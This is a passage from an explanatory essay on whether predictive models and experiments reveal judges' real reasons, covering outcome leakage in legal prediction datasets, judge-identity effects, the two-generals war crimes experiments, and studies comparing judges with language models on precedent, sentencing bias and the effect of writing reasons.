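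One experiment used both kinds of text for the same court. Medvedeva and other colleagues trained models on the facts in final judgments and on the summaries that the European court publishes soon after it receives a complaint. They measured success with the *F1 score*, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted violations that the court also found, and recall is the share of the court's findings of violation that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1, or 100 as a percentage. The best model scored 92 on the final judgments but only 64 on the early summaries. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the early summaries also lack later evidence that properly affected the ruling.

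Leakage can be very hard to see. In 2017 Octavia-Maria Sulea and her colleagues reported F1 scores of about 97 and 99 for rulings of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. Zambrano points out that this court words its opinions according to the result. When it rejects an appeal, it typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" ("whereas, according to the ground of appeal"). When it overturns the lower court, it writes only "alors que" ("whereas"). A program could use this difference in wording to predict the result without learning any French law.

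*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) still tests how well language models predict the outcomes of French cases from the facts section with the ruling removed, though traces of the ruling may remain in that section. In its French sample, 93 percent of the cases come from the Cour de cassation.

### Language models and giveaway phrases

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much traces of the outcome help models predict it. They studied 33,158 claims in the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as dismissal and unpaid wages. A language model had summarised the facts of each case and been instructed to leave out the result. Legal experts read the summaries of 1,128 test claims and thought that about a quarter still revealed the outcome.

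The researchers' main classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases to predict whether a claimant would win, lose or get some other result. They had a language model pick out phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to", and it chose 200. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the three kinds of result.

| What the classifier could use | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
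| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, but no giveaways in the test | 60.85 |
| No giveaways in training or in the test | 61.62 |

The giveaways alone were nearly enough to predict outcomes, yet removing them barely reduced the classifier's performance. Watson and colleagues conclude that their models use leaked information when it is present but can predict outcomes without it. This is plausible, but it depends on whether the list of 200 phrases correctly identified the giveaways. In a blind check of 30 phrases, a law professor agreed with the language model's labels only 53 percent of the time. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", looks more like the name of a claim about wages than a verdict on it. The list may also have missed some real giveaways, which would then have stayed in the text.

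They also asked a language model, DeepSeek v3.1, to predict the outcomes directly. It scored 47 without examples and 54 with five examples, while law PhD students with the same summaries scored about 51. More capable models have appeared since, so these figures are weak evidence of what language models can do now. But a higher score could come from recalling rulings instead of predicting them, since many judgments are public and a model may have seen the test cases, or commentary on them, during training.

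### Predicting the judge

If formalists are right that the law dictates results, knowing which judge will hear a case should not help a program predict the outcome. Zambrano tested this on 18,937 French appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists considerations for these cases but gives them no fixed weights, so judges have a lot of freedom. He trained separate models on the rulings of 13 judges who had each decided more than 300 children's cases, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges.

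The best single-judge model had an F1 score of 92.85 and the best general model scored 82.63, but these figures exaggerate the difference. The first comes from only 63 test rulings by a judge whom Zambrano calls Orillon, of which the model predicted 60 correctly. In a second run with a different balance of training examples, it predicted 57 correctly and scored 86.54. The general model scored 88.59 on the same rulings, so training on a single judge did not help in that run.

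A fairer comparison tests both models on each judge's rulings. In the second run, the single-judge models did better for all 13 judges with one machine-learning method, and for 9 of 13 with each of two others. This is reasonable evidence of a difference, but the difference may not be between judges. Most of the 13 worked at a single court, so their models may have learned local habits or the circumstances of local families. Many cases also involved several children, and Zambrano counted each child as a separate ruling. If siblings were split between the training and test data, a single-judge model could have done well by predicting the same home for the second child as for the first.

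His inputs have the leakage problem too. He chose inputs that could have been known before the judgment, such as each parent's housing and what each had asked for, but a language model extracted them from the finished judgments. One input was whether each parent was fit to look after the child, which may be the question the court had to decide.

Zambrano also cites two results from other researchers. In 2020 Medvedeva and her colleagues predicted the European court's rulings with 65 percent accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. A surname is not a legal reason, but the judge elected for the country being sued normally sits on the case, so the surnames also reveal the country, and some governments violate the Convention far more often than others. The result is therefore weaker evidence for realism than it may seem. In 2025 Claire Barale and her colleagues reported an F1 score of 89.8 for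 asylum decisions. It rose to 93.8 when they used only six judges with extreme grant rates, and the judge's identity was a better predictor than the legal explanations. Asylum judges' grant rates vary widely, so including the judge's identity helps a model predict decisions, but the variation need not come from prejudice.

Since March 2019, it has been a crime in France to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. According to Zambrano, the penalty is up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000. He replaced each judge's name with a dictionary word before linking the judge to any results.

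The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the ban. It accepted that profiling could put pressure on judges or encourage people to shop for a favourable court. These are serious concerns, but the ban also makes it harder to check whether a judge's published reasons are her real ones. Comparing her rulings in similar cases is one of the few ways to check, and a French litigant cannot lawfully use a program to compare her record with her colleagues'.

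### An accurate model that missed the rules

With real rulings, nobody knows for certain which rules the judges followed. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, avoided this difficulty by generating the decisions themselves. They repeated a 1993 experiment by Trevor Bench-Capon with an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant had to meet all six conditions:

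1. She was at least 60, or he was at least 65.
2. The applicant had paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The patient was the applicant's spouse.
4. The applicant was not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant's savings were below a limit of £3,000.
6. The applicant lived less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient was staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient was only attending appointments.

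The researchers produced 2,400 applications with the correct decisions, added 52 irrelevant pieces of information to each, and trained neural networks on them. The networks were about 99 percent accurate on new applications of the same kind. Steging and colleagues then tested them on applicants who all met every other condition but only some of whom met the one about age. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 53 percent, about the same as guessing. It was 50 percent in a similar test of the distance condition.

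The networks had done so well on the ordinary test because most unsuccessful applicants failed several conditions, 4.1 on average. Someone who was too young had usually also missed contributions or saved too much. A program that checked only four of the six conditions could have classified nearly 99 percent of the applications correctly. After training on 50,000 examples in which each unsuccessful applicant failed exactly one condition, the simplest network scored about 98.5 percent on the age test and 97 percent on the distance test.

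The same thing happened with real law. Under the Dutch civil code, someone who causes damage by an unlawful act has to pay for it only if the act can be imputed to him, for instance because he was at fault. Steging and colleagues reduced these rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples were 98 to 99 percent accurate on ordinary tests. But when the act could not be imputed to the person and every other condition was met, the most complex network wrongly classified him as liable 87.5 percent of the time.

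This is usually a warning about programs that decide cases, but it also undermines the argument that successful prediction supports legal realism. The imaginary officials who awarded the hospital benefit were perfect formalists. They applied all six rules every time, and some applicants lost only because of their age. Yet a network that had not learned the age rule could predict 99 percent of their decisions. An observer who concluded from the network's success that age played no part in the decisions would have been wrong.

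Zambrano's study of French custody rulings shows how easily one could mistake a factor's predictive power for its importance to judges. The best predictors by far were what the parents had asked for and what the child wanted. Removing information about abuse, neglect and addiction hardly changed accuracy, and Zambrano saw a gap between the importance one would expect such evidence to have and its effect on the results. But only about 7 percent of the rulings reported abuse by the father, so abuse could decide every one of those cases and still have little effect on average accuracy. The parents' requests may also predict so well partly because French judges have to rule within the limits of what the parties ask for.

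### Why a good predictor is not a reason

Simple features can therefore predict the decisions of judges who follow the law, provided that the features correlate with whatever the law makes relevant. Having a lawyer might predict success because lawyers turn down hopeless cases, even if no judge cares who has one. Some predictors could not be anyone's reasons. For example, one topic that Aletras and colleagues' classifier used to predict violations of the right to a fair trial included the words "January", "February" and "lodged".

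Realists have a stronger case when the predictive feature has no plausible connection with the legal merits, such as the identity of a randomly assigned judge. Even then, a successful prediction doesn't show whether the judges' opinions honestly explain why they decide differently.

The lawyers Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell objected to the whole project in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviourism* (2018). They criticised Aletras and colleagues for relying on texts that the court had written after deciding. They also argued that such researchers treat a judge as behaviourist psychologists once treated people, as a device that turns inputs into outputs, and so lose interest in whether anyone has persuaded her. A lawyer advising a client can reasonably reply that he needs to know what the court will do, whatever the reason. But a prediction that a judge will probably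 refuse parole gives her no reason to refuse it.

In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken (2021) reach a similar conclusion about courts that might consult such programs. They accept that following predictions could reduce the number of wrong decisions in the long run. But this would require major technical advances, and lawyers would have to care more about the overall error rate than about justice in the case before them. Suppose 80 percent of similar claims fail. A judge who rejects them all will usually be right, but she cannot tell from the figure whether this claimant is among the other 20 percent.

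Bex and Prakken argue that any useful information a program can give a judge about a single case will be in its explanation, not its prediction. An explanation might point her to a precedent she had overlooked, which she could then read for herself. It could do this even if it misdescribed how the program reached its answer. Medvedeva and McBride note that some systems use machine learning to predict the decision and then produce a legal justification by other means, so the justification does not describe the steps that led to the prediction.

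## Experiments in which judges and language models decide the same cases

Unlike a researcher working from court records, an experimenter can make sure that cases are alike. The experimenter gives many judges the same invented case, changes a detail at random, and compares their rulings and written reasons. This is about as close as anyone can come to repeating the parole hearing and changing only how pleasant the prisoner is.

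### Two generals

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges worked on tablets that held both sides' briefs, a list of agreed facts, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one precedent. At the end they wrote a short summary of their reasons.

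The defendant had been the most senior officer in his country's army. He had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied armed group in Bosnia, knowing that the group was attacking civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. The statute does not define aiding and abetting. Both sides accepted that he had not aimed his help specifically at the crimes, so the appeal depended on one question of law, whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" to a crime.

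Spamann and Klöhn varied two things, one of which was the precedent the judges received. Some received *Vasiljević*, which described aiding and abetting as specifically directed help, but only in passing, while explaining a different basis for liability. The others received *Šainović*, which had rejected the requirement of specific direction after a long discussion, though its facts were somewhat different.

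The defendant also varied. Some judges decided the case of Ante Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and helped lead a reconciliation commission. The others decided the case of Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Remorse can properly affect a sentence, but it has no bearing on whether a man aided a crime twenty years earlier.

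The judges affirmed the Serb's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the Croat's, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors who answered a survey had expected the precedent to have the stronger effect. According to the votes listed in the study's *Online Appendix*, 7 of the 17 judges who decided the Croat's case affirmed, or 41 percent, which puts the rate for the Serb at about 86 percent.

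The judges' reasons dealt with the precedent, the statute and policy. According to Spamann and Klöhn, they did not mention the defendants' characteristics. One judge came close by referring to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over", but that judge affirmed the Croat's conviction and dismissed the remorse.

### Influence and concealment

This experiment tests more directly than court records can whether the reasons in an opinion produced the result. It assigned each judge a general at random, so scheduling habits and the quality of the lawyers cannot explain the gap. If the figures are right, at least 45% of such judges would have voted differently with the other general, yet their opinions explained the votes entirely by law and policy.

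The legal reasons may still have partly influenced the decisions. Every judge read nearly the same policy arguments, so the experiment could not detect the influence of those arguments. Both precedents were also weak enough for a conscientious judge to set aside.

This evidence partly supports the concealment claim. The opinions left out an influence on the result, but nothing shows that the judges knew about it. A judge may have found the prosecution's brief more convincing when the defendant was Vuković and then sincerely reported that the brief had convinced her.

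The reasons in the *Online Appendix* show how easily the same materials could support either vote. One judge who was given *Vasiljević* voted to reverse and treated it as settling the question. Others voted to affirm and dismissed the same passage as *dicta*, remarks that were unnecessary to the court's decision and that later courts need not follow. One judge who was given *Šainović* and voted to reverse wrote that the question was still open. Another accepted that specific direction was unnecessary but found that the general had not contributed enough to the crimes, a point the parties had not disputed. Most of these are ordinary legal arguments, and a reader who saw only one of the opinions would have little reason to suspect it. In experiments with judges published in 2019, John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li studied such techniques for rationalizing a biased result.

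The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. If the defendant made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. But with only 32 judges, a few votes can change its size considerably. At least three judges seem to have entered the wrong vote, since they gave reasons for affirming but were recorded as voting to reverse. Correcting those three votes would narrow the gap by about five points.

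The two generals also differed in several ways, so nobody can say whether the judges responded to remorse, nationality or later career. The Serb's case involved the siege of Sarajevo and the Croat's involved Mostar, and some judges may have remembered more about Sarajevo. Nobody would go to prison or go free because of the ruling, the law was unfamiliar, and one judge complained of having too little time to form a judgment. Like the parole statistics, the result does not identify which judges would have changed their votes.

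### More judges and another case

The researchers later gave the case to judges in six more countries. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports on 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. For judges outside the United States, the researchers added a much stronger precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision to acquit on exactly these facts.

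Even so, judges who had this precedent affirmed the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges whose precedent went against the defendant. The affirmance rates for the two generals differed by nine points. Neither difference quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the one between the generals came close. The 299 judges also include 29 Americans from the first experiment, whose gap between the generals was far larger, so the gap in the other six countries was probably nearer five points. The American result looks like an exception or an overestimate.

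The judges then chose a prison sentence after reading an example that mentioned 10, 25 or 40 years, a number that had nothing to do with the defendant. Those who saw a higher number tended to choose longer sentences. The effect was weak but statistically clear.

Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent cannot matter much more than these biases, but their figures are also consistent with a large effect. They express the effect as an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of affirmances for each reversal, and the plausible values run from 0.7 to 4.0. A ratio of 4 would be the difference, for example, between affirming 80 percent of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and 50 percent (odds of 1 to 1). They also accept that judges follow precedent when everyone agrees on what it requires, as American courts did after the Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage in 2015.

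The Chinese judges behaved differently from the rest. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, except for a few officially selected "Guiding Cases", and most Chinese judges have said in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their work. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, found that 60 percent of the judges given the strong precedent for the defendant reversed his conviction, compared with 14 and 18 percent of those given the other two precedents. Computer records of which documents were on the screen showed that the judges spent 13 percent of their time on the precedent and 4 percent on statutes. While 68 percent of them opened the precedent first, only 29 percent mentioned it in their reasons.

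The influence the judges left out was a respectable legal reason, not the kind of disreputable motive that realists usually suspect, such as dislike of the defendant. The judges probably left it out because Chinese judgments do not mention such reasons. The conventions for writing opinions can therefore make an opinion inaccurate about how a case was decided, even when the judge has nothing to be ashamed of. But the result comes from only 48 judges and needs repeating, especially since the Indian judges in the larger study showed no sign of following the strong precedent.

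Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They varied the law, its form (a firm rule or a flexible standard), and which party deserved sympathy. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. This counts against the simple view that judges put their feelings before the law.

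### The same cases before language models

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. (Eric Posner is a law professor at the University of Chicago, not the judge Richard Posner.) The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The American judges had shown the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran called the model a formalist judge. They tried various instructions to make it decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

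Law students had shown the same pattern, following the precedent and ignoring the general's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 91 students at elite American law schools with 31 of the judges. Perhaps the students had learned how judges explain decisions but not yet how judges make them. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggests that language models are in a similar position because developers train them on the "official story" of law found in judicial opinions, which leaves out the motives and institutional pressures behind the rulings.

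In 2026 Posner and Saran repeated the car accident experiment with a newer model, GPT-5. The task was to decide which of two states' laws applied. GPT-5 followed the law in every trial, while the 61 judges had done so 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

Researchers can learn more about a model than about a judge from these experiments, because they can restart the model and give it the same case with the other general as the defendant. They don't have to infer from group averages what it would have done. If GPT-4o's answer changes with the precedent but not with the defendant, then when it cites the precedent in its opinion, it is citing at least one thing that affected the answer. Researchers would need separate tests to find out whether the rest of its stated reasoning produced the answer. Posner warned in the lecture that models' reasons may not be "the motivations for their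 actual decisions".

### Formalism on request

A model's formalism also depends on what its user asks for. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. In each short case, a legal rule conflicted with a just result.

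People tended to balance the rules against justice. Models largely ignored justice in their decisions and reasoning when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide justly. Asking them to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. Requiring them to give reasons made little difference.

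So "formalist" describes how these models respond to a certain instruction. A court that used such a model would have to choose between law and justice when it wrote the instruction, whereas a human judge can weigh them again in each case. Katz and Zamir also found that providing precedents had little effect, although GPT-4o had responded strongly to precedent in the war crimes appeal. The most likely explanation is that precedent mattered in the appeal because the statute left the offence undefined, while Katz and Zamir's cases already included a rule.

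### Bias in models' verdicts and sentences

Models look worse in studies that ask them to choose a sentence or an amount of money. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or education, the judge's age, or whether the court had broadcast the trial online. They left out offences for which the detail was legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation is in a bribery case. They tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions.

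A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a changed sentence does not prove that the changed detail was responsible. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested whether sentences moved consistently in one direction between versions of the same judgment. They found pervasive bias, especially for personal characteristics, and larger or newer models were not significantly fairer. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' own biases, although a correlation among 16 models cannot establish that.

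Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, ran a much smaller test on five models, averaging ten answers to each question. One case concerned employment discrimination by a company described as either ordinary or prestigious. ChatGPT 5 Thinking awarded the employees an average of $13.9 million against the ordinary company and $21.8 million against the prestigious one. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded $24.3 million and $74.5 million, about the threefold difference that Liu used as the human benchmark. Some of the difference could be legitimate, since a prestigious company is probably richer and American courts may consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages.

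Models may still be more consistent than judges. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own were. The researchers treat that average as a minimal standard of accuracy, because nobody knows the correct sentence. But if judges on average punish one group too harshly, a model that stays close to the average will do the same, with fewer exceptions.

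Experiments with simulated jurors are harder to interpret. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports that models returned guilty verdicts 21 percent of the time and people 49 percent, and that both were biased against white defendants. The models also rated guilt as more likely when the accuser had reported the crime sooner, which could be reasonable given the evidence. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), the simulated jurors stuck to early impressions and were swayed by ideology and by affinity with the defendant. However, the researchers had assigned them personal profiles, so a model that favoured a defendant resembling its character may have been portraying that character accurately.

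The same caution applies less to an updated version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which had 40 models vote as a Supreme Court justice in 1,749 cases without giving them a political character to play. On an ideological scale based on these votes, GPT 5.4 Mini was among the models near the centre, while several small, older models were further to the left than Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. As with the justices, the votes cannot show whether a political preference or a view of the law came first.

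These findings are compatible with GPT-5's perfect record. The accident case had an answer that a careful reader could derive from the law. Supreme Court cases seldom have one, and no rule fixes an exact sentence or award. Models, like judges, may be most open to outside influences where the law leaves a choice. Testing this directly would require researchers to vary how much the law settles while keeping the defendant's characteristics the same.

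A new experiment would also need current models. The results for the war crimes and accident cases come mainly from GPT-4o and GPT-5, and OpenAI has released several generations since. The Supreme Court study used the more recent GPT 5.4 Mini, but asked it only for votes, not reasons. Hu and colleagues found that newer models were no fairer, which is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away, though they tested only models available in 2025.

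### Is sympathy a mistake?

Posner and Saran do not conclude that the models are better judges. They point out that GPT-4o's decisions closely matched those of students, whom most people would consider unqualified to judge. They argue that judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. In their 2026 paper, they count any departure from the law as an error, but add that a judge who applies a flexible standard may be using discretion the standard gives her.

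The comparison with students is weak evidence. Students are unqualified to be judges because they lack experience of running trials and assessing witnesses, but neither experiment tested those skills. Their inexperience does not make them wrong to ignore a general's nationality.

Whether sympathy is a mistake depends on what the judge is responding to. In Katz and Zamir's cases, the facts that aroused sympathy were reasons to think the rule would work unjustly, and a judge who made an exception could defend it for every similar case. The war crimes votes are hard to defend in this way, because nobody would propose a rule that supplying a murderous militia is a crime only if the supplier is unrepentant. The best defence is that some judges thought 27 years too harsh for a remorseful man and, because the appeal concerned only his conviction, could spare him only by reversing it. But they would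 then have used a ruling about the meaning of aiding and abetting to correct a sentence, and later defendants without remorse would benefit from that ruling.

The accident case gives even less support to the idea that judges depart from rules out of wisdom. Sympathy had no detectable effect on those decisions, so it cannot explain why the judges often departed from the law. Some may have been using their discretion under the flexible standard, but there was only weak evidence that judges followed firm rules more closely than the standard. The University of Chicago Law School account of Posner's lecture also mentions occasional factual and legal errors.

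A judge who departs from a rule for a good reason can say so, as courts do when they refuse to apply a statute to a case the legislature plainly did not foresee. Other judges can then accept or reject the exception. None of the judges who reversed the Croat's conviction wrote that his remorse had counted in his favour. They may not have noticed its effect, or they may have known that they could not defend it in a published opinion. Either way, they did not make a considered exception to the rule.

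## Whether having to write reasons changes the decision

The American judges who decided the generals' appeal wrote their reasons only after reaching a verdict. Zhuang Liu points out in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016) that they could no longer change the verdict by then. Defenders of published reasons often argue that judges decide differently when they have to justify a ruling they can still change. If so, writing an opinion can affect the result even when the judge began with a hunch.

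Having to write reasons could change a judge's decision in several ways. Giving a reason commits her to it in later cases. A higher court can check the reason, and other readers can criticise it. She may also notice while writing that her argument is bad, which is the only one of these effects that doesn't depend on someone else reading what she wrote.

### Commitment to later cases

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that someone who gives a reason takes on a commitment, though not an absolute one, to decide the same way wherever that reason applies. This is because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. A decision to refuse parole concerns one prisoner, but the reason "he assaulted another inmate within the past year" applies to every prisoner who has done the same.

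Suppose the parole judge wrote the longer sentence explaining why she refused the surly man. A month later she hears a man with the same file, including an assault eight months ago, but he is charming and she would like to release him. If she had written only "parole refused" in the first case, she could release him without contradicting herself. But the rule she wrote covers him too. She can follow it and refuse him, or release him and admit that the rule was too strict, which would give the first man a good argument for a new hearing. Or, since she can hardly cite his charm, she can look for another difference between the cases, such as that the second man's victim had threatened him.

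The rule binds her even if the assault was not her real reason in the first case. So the commitment argument supports a duty to publish reasons, but not a duty to publish the real ones. Publishing reasons may still help to expose a hidden one, because a judge who keeps releasing charming men and refusing to release surly ones will find it hard to keep her opinions consistent.

Lawyers call the search for a relevant difference *distinguishing* the earlier case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists when two cases count as "the same" among the main philosophical problems about precedent. In *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, Rigoni (2014) defends theories that make room for distinguishing. He also considers an objection by Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, who think the supposed limits on how a judge may reformulate an earlier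 rule are illusory. If they are right, the parole judge can always find a way to avoid the earlier rule. But her exception is also a reason, so it commits her in later cases.

She can also avoid commitment from the start by writing vaguely. "In view of all the circumstances" would bind her to almost nothing. But a clear rule may be a bad one. Refusing everyone who has committed an assault within a year might suit the man in front of her but be far too harsh on someone who pushed another prisoner in a lunch queue. Schauer later raised this problem himself, arguing that the case before a judge can mislead her about the other cases her rule will govern.

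### Appeal courts and other readers

Written reasons give the losing side something to challenge. If the parole judge wrongly believes that the law bars release for a year after any assault, a refusal without reasons hides the mistake, while a written opinion lets an appeal court correct it. Knowing this, she may check the statute before she decides. But any defensible reason will protect her decision on appeal, and in a close case she can find one for either result.

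Psychologists have found that having to justify decisions to others does not reliably improve them. Chen and Libgober discuss this research in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (2023), drawing on a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. People who expect to justify themselves to an unknown audience remain just as biased if they pay more attention but don't think of a new approach. They may become more biased if one option is easier to justify. For a parole judge, that option is probably refusal, since she can point to the assault. Critics are also more likely to blame her for a crime by someone she released than for keeping someone in prison a year longer than necessary.

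Liu tested the effect of an audience on Chinese judges. He told some of them that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning in a legal writing class, without knowing who had written them. These judges decided no differently from the rest. But judges who have to sign their opinions have more at stake, and Liu acknowledges that anonymous publicity may have been too weak to have an effect.

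### Putting thoughts into words

When judges say that an opinion "won't write", they mean that trying to write it changed their minds. Oldfather looked for support in psychology and found that putting thoughts into words helps people do some tasks and makes them worse at others.

Explaining their moves aloud helps people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move discs between pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Writing can also help with *framing effects*, in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose. Customers, for example, tend to keep extra insurance cover that comes with the standard package but not to add it for a fee, even when the prices are the same. In three experiments, Winston Sieck and Frank Yates found that people who wrote out their thinking were less susceptible to these effects.

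By contrast, people who have to describe a face concentrate on features they can name, pay less attention to how the features fit together, and then recognise the face less well. The psychologist Jonathan Schooler calls this *verbal overshadowing*. He and his colleagues also tested people on riddles that depend on a sudden insight. In one, a dealer is offered a bronze coin stamped "544 B.C." and calls the police, because nobody at that time could have known to date a coin that way. People who had to describe their thinking solved fewer of these riddles than people who didn't, but did just as well on logic problems.

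Sieck and colleagues asked people how closely pairs of stories resembled each other. Those who had to justify their answers in writing paid more attention to surface similarities and less to underlying structure. For lawyers this is the most worrying result, because judges draw analogies whenever they apply precedents. Cardozo's court had to look past the differences in appearance between a car, a loaded gun and a bottle of poison to compare what happens when the maker of each is careless.

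Oldfather concludes that writing reasons makes no difference to easy cases and improves most others. He thinks it may do harm when a judge has to weigh many things that are hard to express, such as whether a piece of evidence would prejudice a jury more than inform it. The same may be true of parole, where an assault and the lack of an address are easy to write down but a well-founded impression that a man has changed is not. A judge who has to write may therefore give the assault too much weight. Her published reasons would then be her real ones, but having to write them would have made her decision worse.

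Oldfather presents it as a possibility that having to write reasons changes the decision, and he calls the research on written justification "exceptionally thin". A writer can reread and repair an argument more easily than a speaker can, and experience may also protect judges from any harm this does. The psychologists chose tasks whose answers they could score as better or worse, but many legal questions have no agreed answer.

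### Chinese judges and a stolen bribe

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Zhuang Liu (2018) tested how writing reasons affects serving judges' decisions. The details of the first two studies come from his dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the work. In September 2016 he recruited 145 judges attending short courses in Zhejiang, China. They read about a woman whom three men had robbed in her car. She chased their motorcycle to get her wallet back and negligently hit it, killing one of the men. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone too far and was guilty of manslaughter.

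Half the judges also learned that the woman was a government official and that the stolen 80,360 yuan came from a bribe she had solicited that day. Another court would try her for the bribe, so it should not have affected this case. Some judges decided immediately, some wrote down their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before entering a decision.

| What the judges did first | Average sentence, bribe mentioned (years) | Average sentence, bribe not mentioned (years) | Difference |
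|---|---|---|---|
| Decided immediately | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited one minute | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons and waiting each seem to have removed about three-quarters of the bribe's effect. But each average comes from only about two dozen judges, and neither reduction was statistically significant by the usual threshold, so either could be due to chance.

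The verdicts also follow this pattern less clearly than the sentences do. Among judges who decided immediately, the conviction rate was 15 percentage points higher when they knew about the bribe. The gap was still 14 points among judges who only waited, but there was almost no gap among those who wrote reasons. With so few judges, these differences could also be due to chance, but they are a reason not to treat a pause as a full substitute for writing.

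Liu checked whether writing just makes judges respond less to everything about a defendant. In a second case, a poor man whose employer had not paid him for three months stole 23,172 yuan from his co-workers. Some judges learned that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. Knowing this added roughly a year to their sentences, whether they wrote reasons, waited or decided immediately. So if writing weakened the effect of the bribe, it did not weaken the effect of a fact judges were supposed to consider.

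In the bribe case, judges who wrote reasons first were less confident, at 64 percent on average, than judges who decided immediately, at 72 percent. Oldfather had suspected that writing might instead make judges more confident without improving their decisions. Liu suggests that the judges who wrote reasons had noticed a conflict between their first reaction and the arguments. In the theft case, which contained no such conflict, writing did not lower confidence.

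Judges who wrote reasons spent an average of 322 seconds on the bribe case before deciding, less than two minutes longer than the 206 seconds spent by those who decided immediately. They were not writing judicial opinions, so the result cannot show how spending a week on a draft would affect a judge's decision.

In the third study of the published article, judges delegated the writing of their reasons, much as many judges have law clerks write their opinions. Liu found that delegation reinforced the bias. If this holds more widely, a court that attaches reasons to every ruling gets the benefit only if the person who decides works them out.

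### Party labels and a witness with a record

Larger experiments have found smaller effects. Chen and Libgober tested not officials but American adults chosen to resemble the national population, and asked some of them to explain their view in a few sentences before choosing a policy. In one experiment, 4,679 supporters of the two main parties considered a plan to improve highways. Telling people that their own party backed the plan, rather than the opposing party, raised support by about 30 percentage points, and having to give reasons made almost no difference to the size of this effect.

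A more structured exercise worked better. Some participants had to say what they would pay to shorten a journey by half an hour, multiply this by ten billion journeys, and subtract the plan's cost of $15 billion. Although they were free to ignore the answer, the effect of the party label fell by 11 points. It fell even among people whose calculations made no sense, so perhaps just having to think about costs and benefits helped. Chen and Libgober suggest that people who only had to explain themselves could fall back on a vague but plausible reason for supporting their side.

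Giving reasons helped somewhat more in an experiment about crop insurance. People who gave no reasons supported a scheme equally whether it created 500 jobs or 2,500. Among those who gave reasons, support was about ten points higher for the larger number, a result of borderline statistical significance. In a third experiment, on framing, reasons alone had no clear effect, but reasons and calculations together roughly halved the bias. A general duty to explain may therefore improve judges' decisions less than a duty to answer particular questions, such as what this prisoner has done since the assault.

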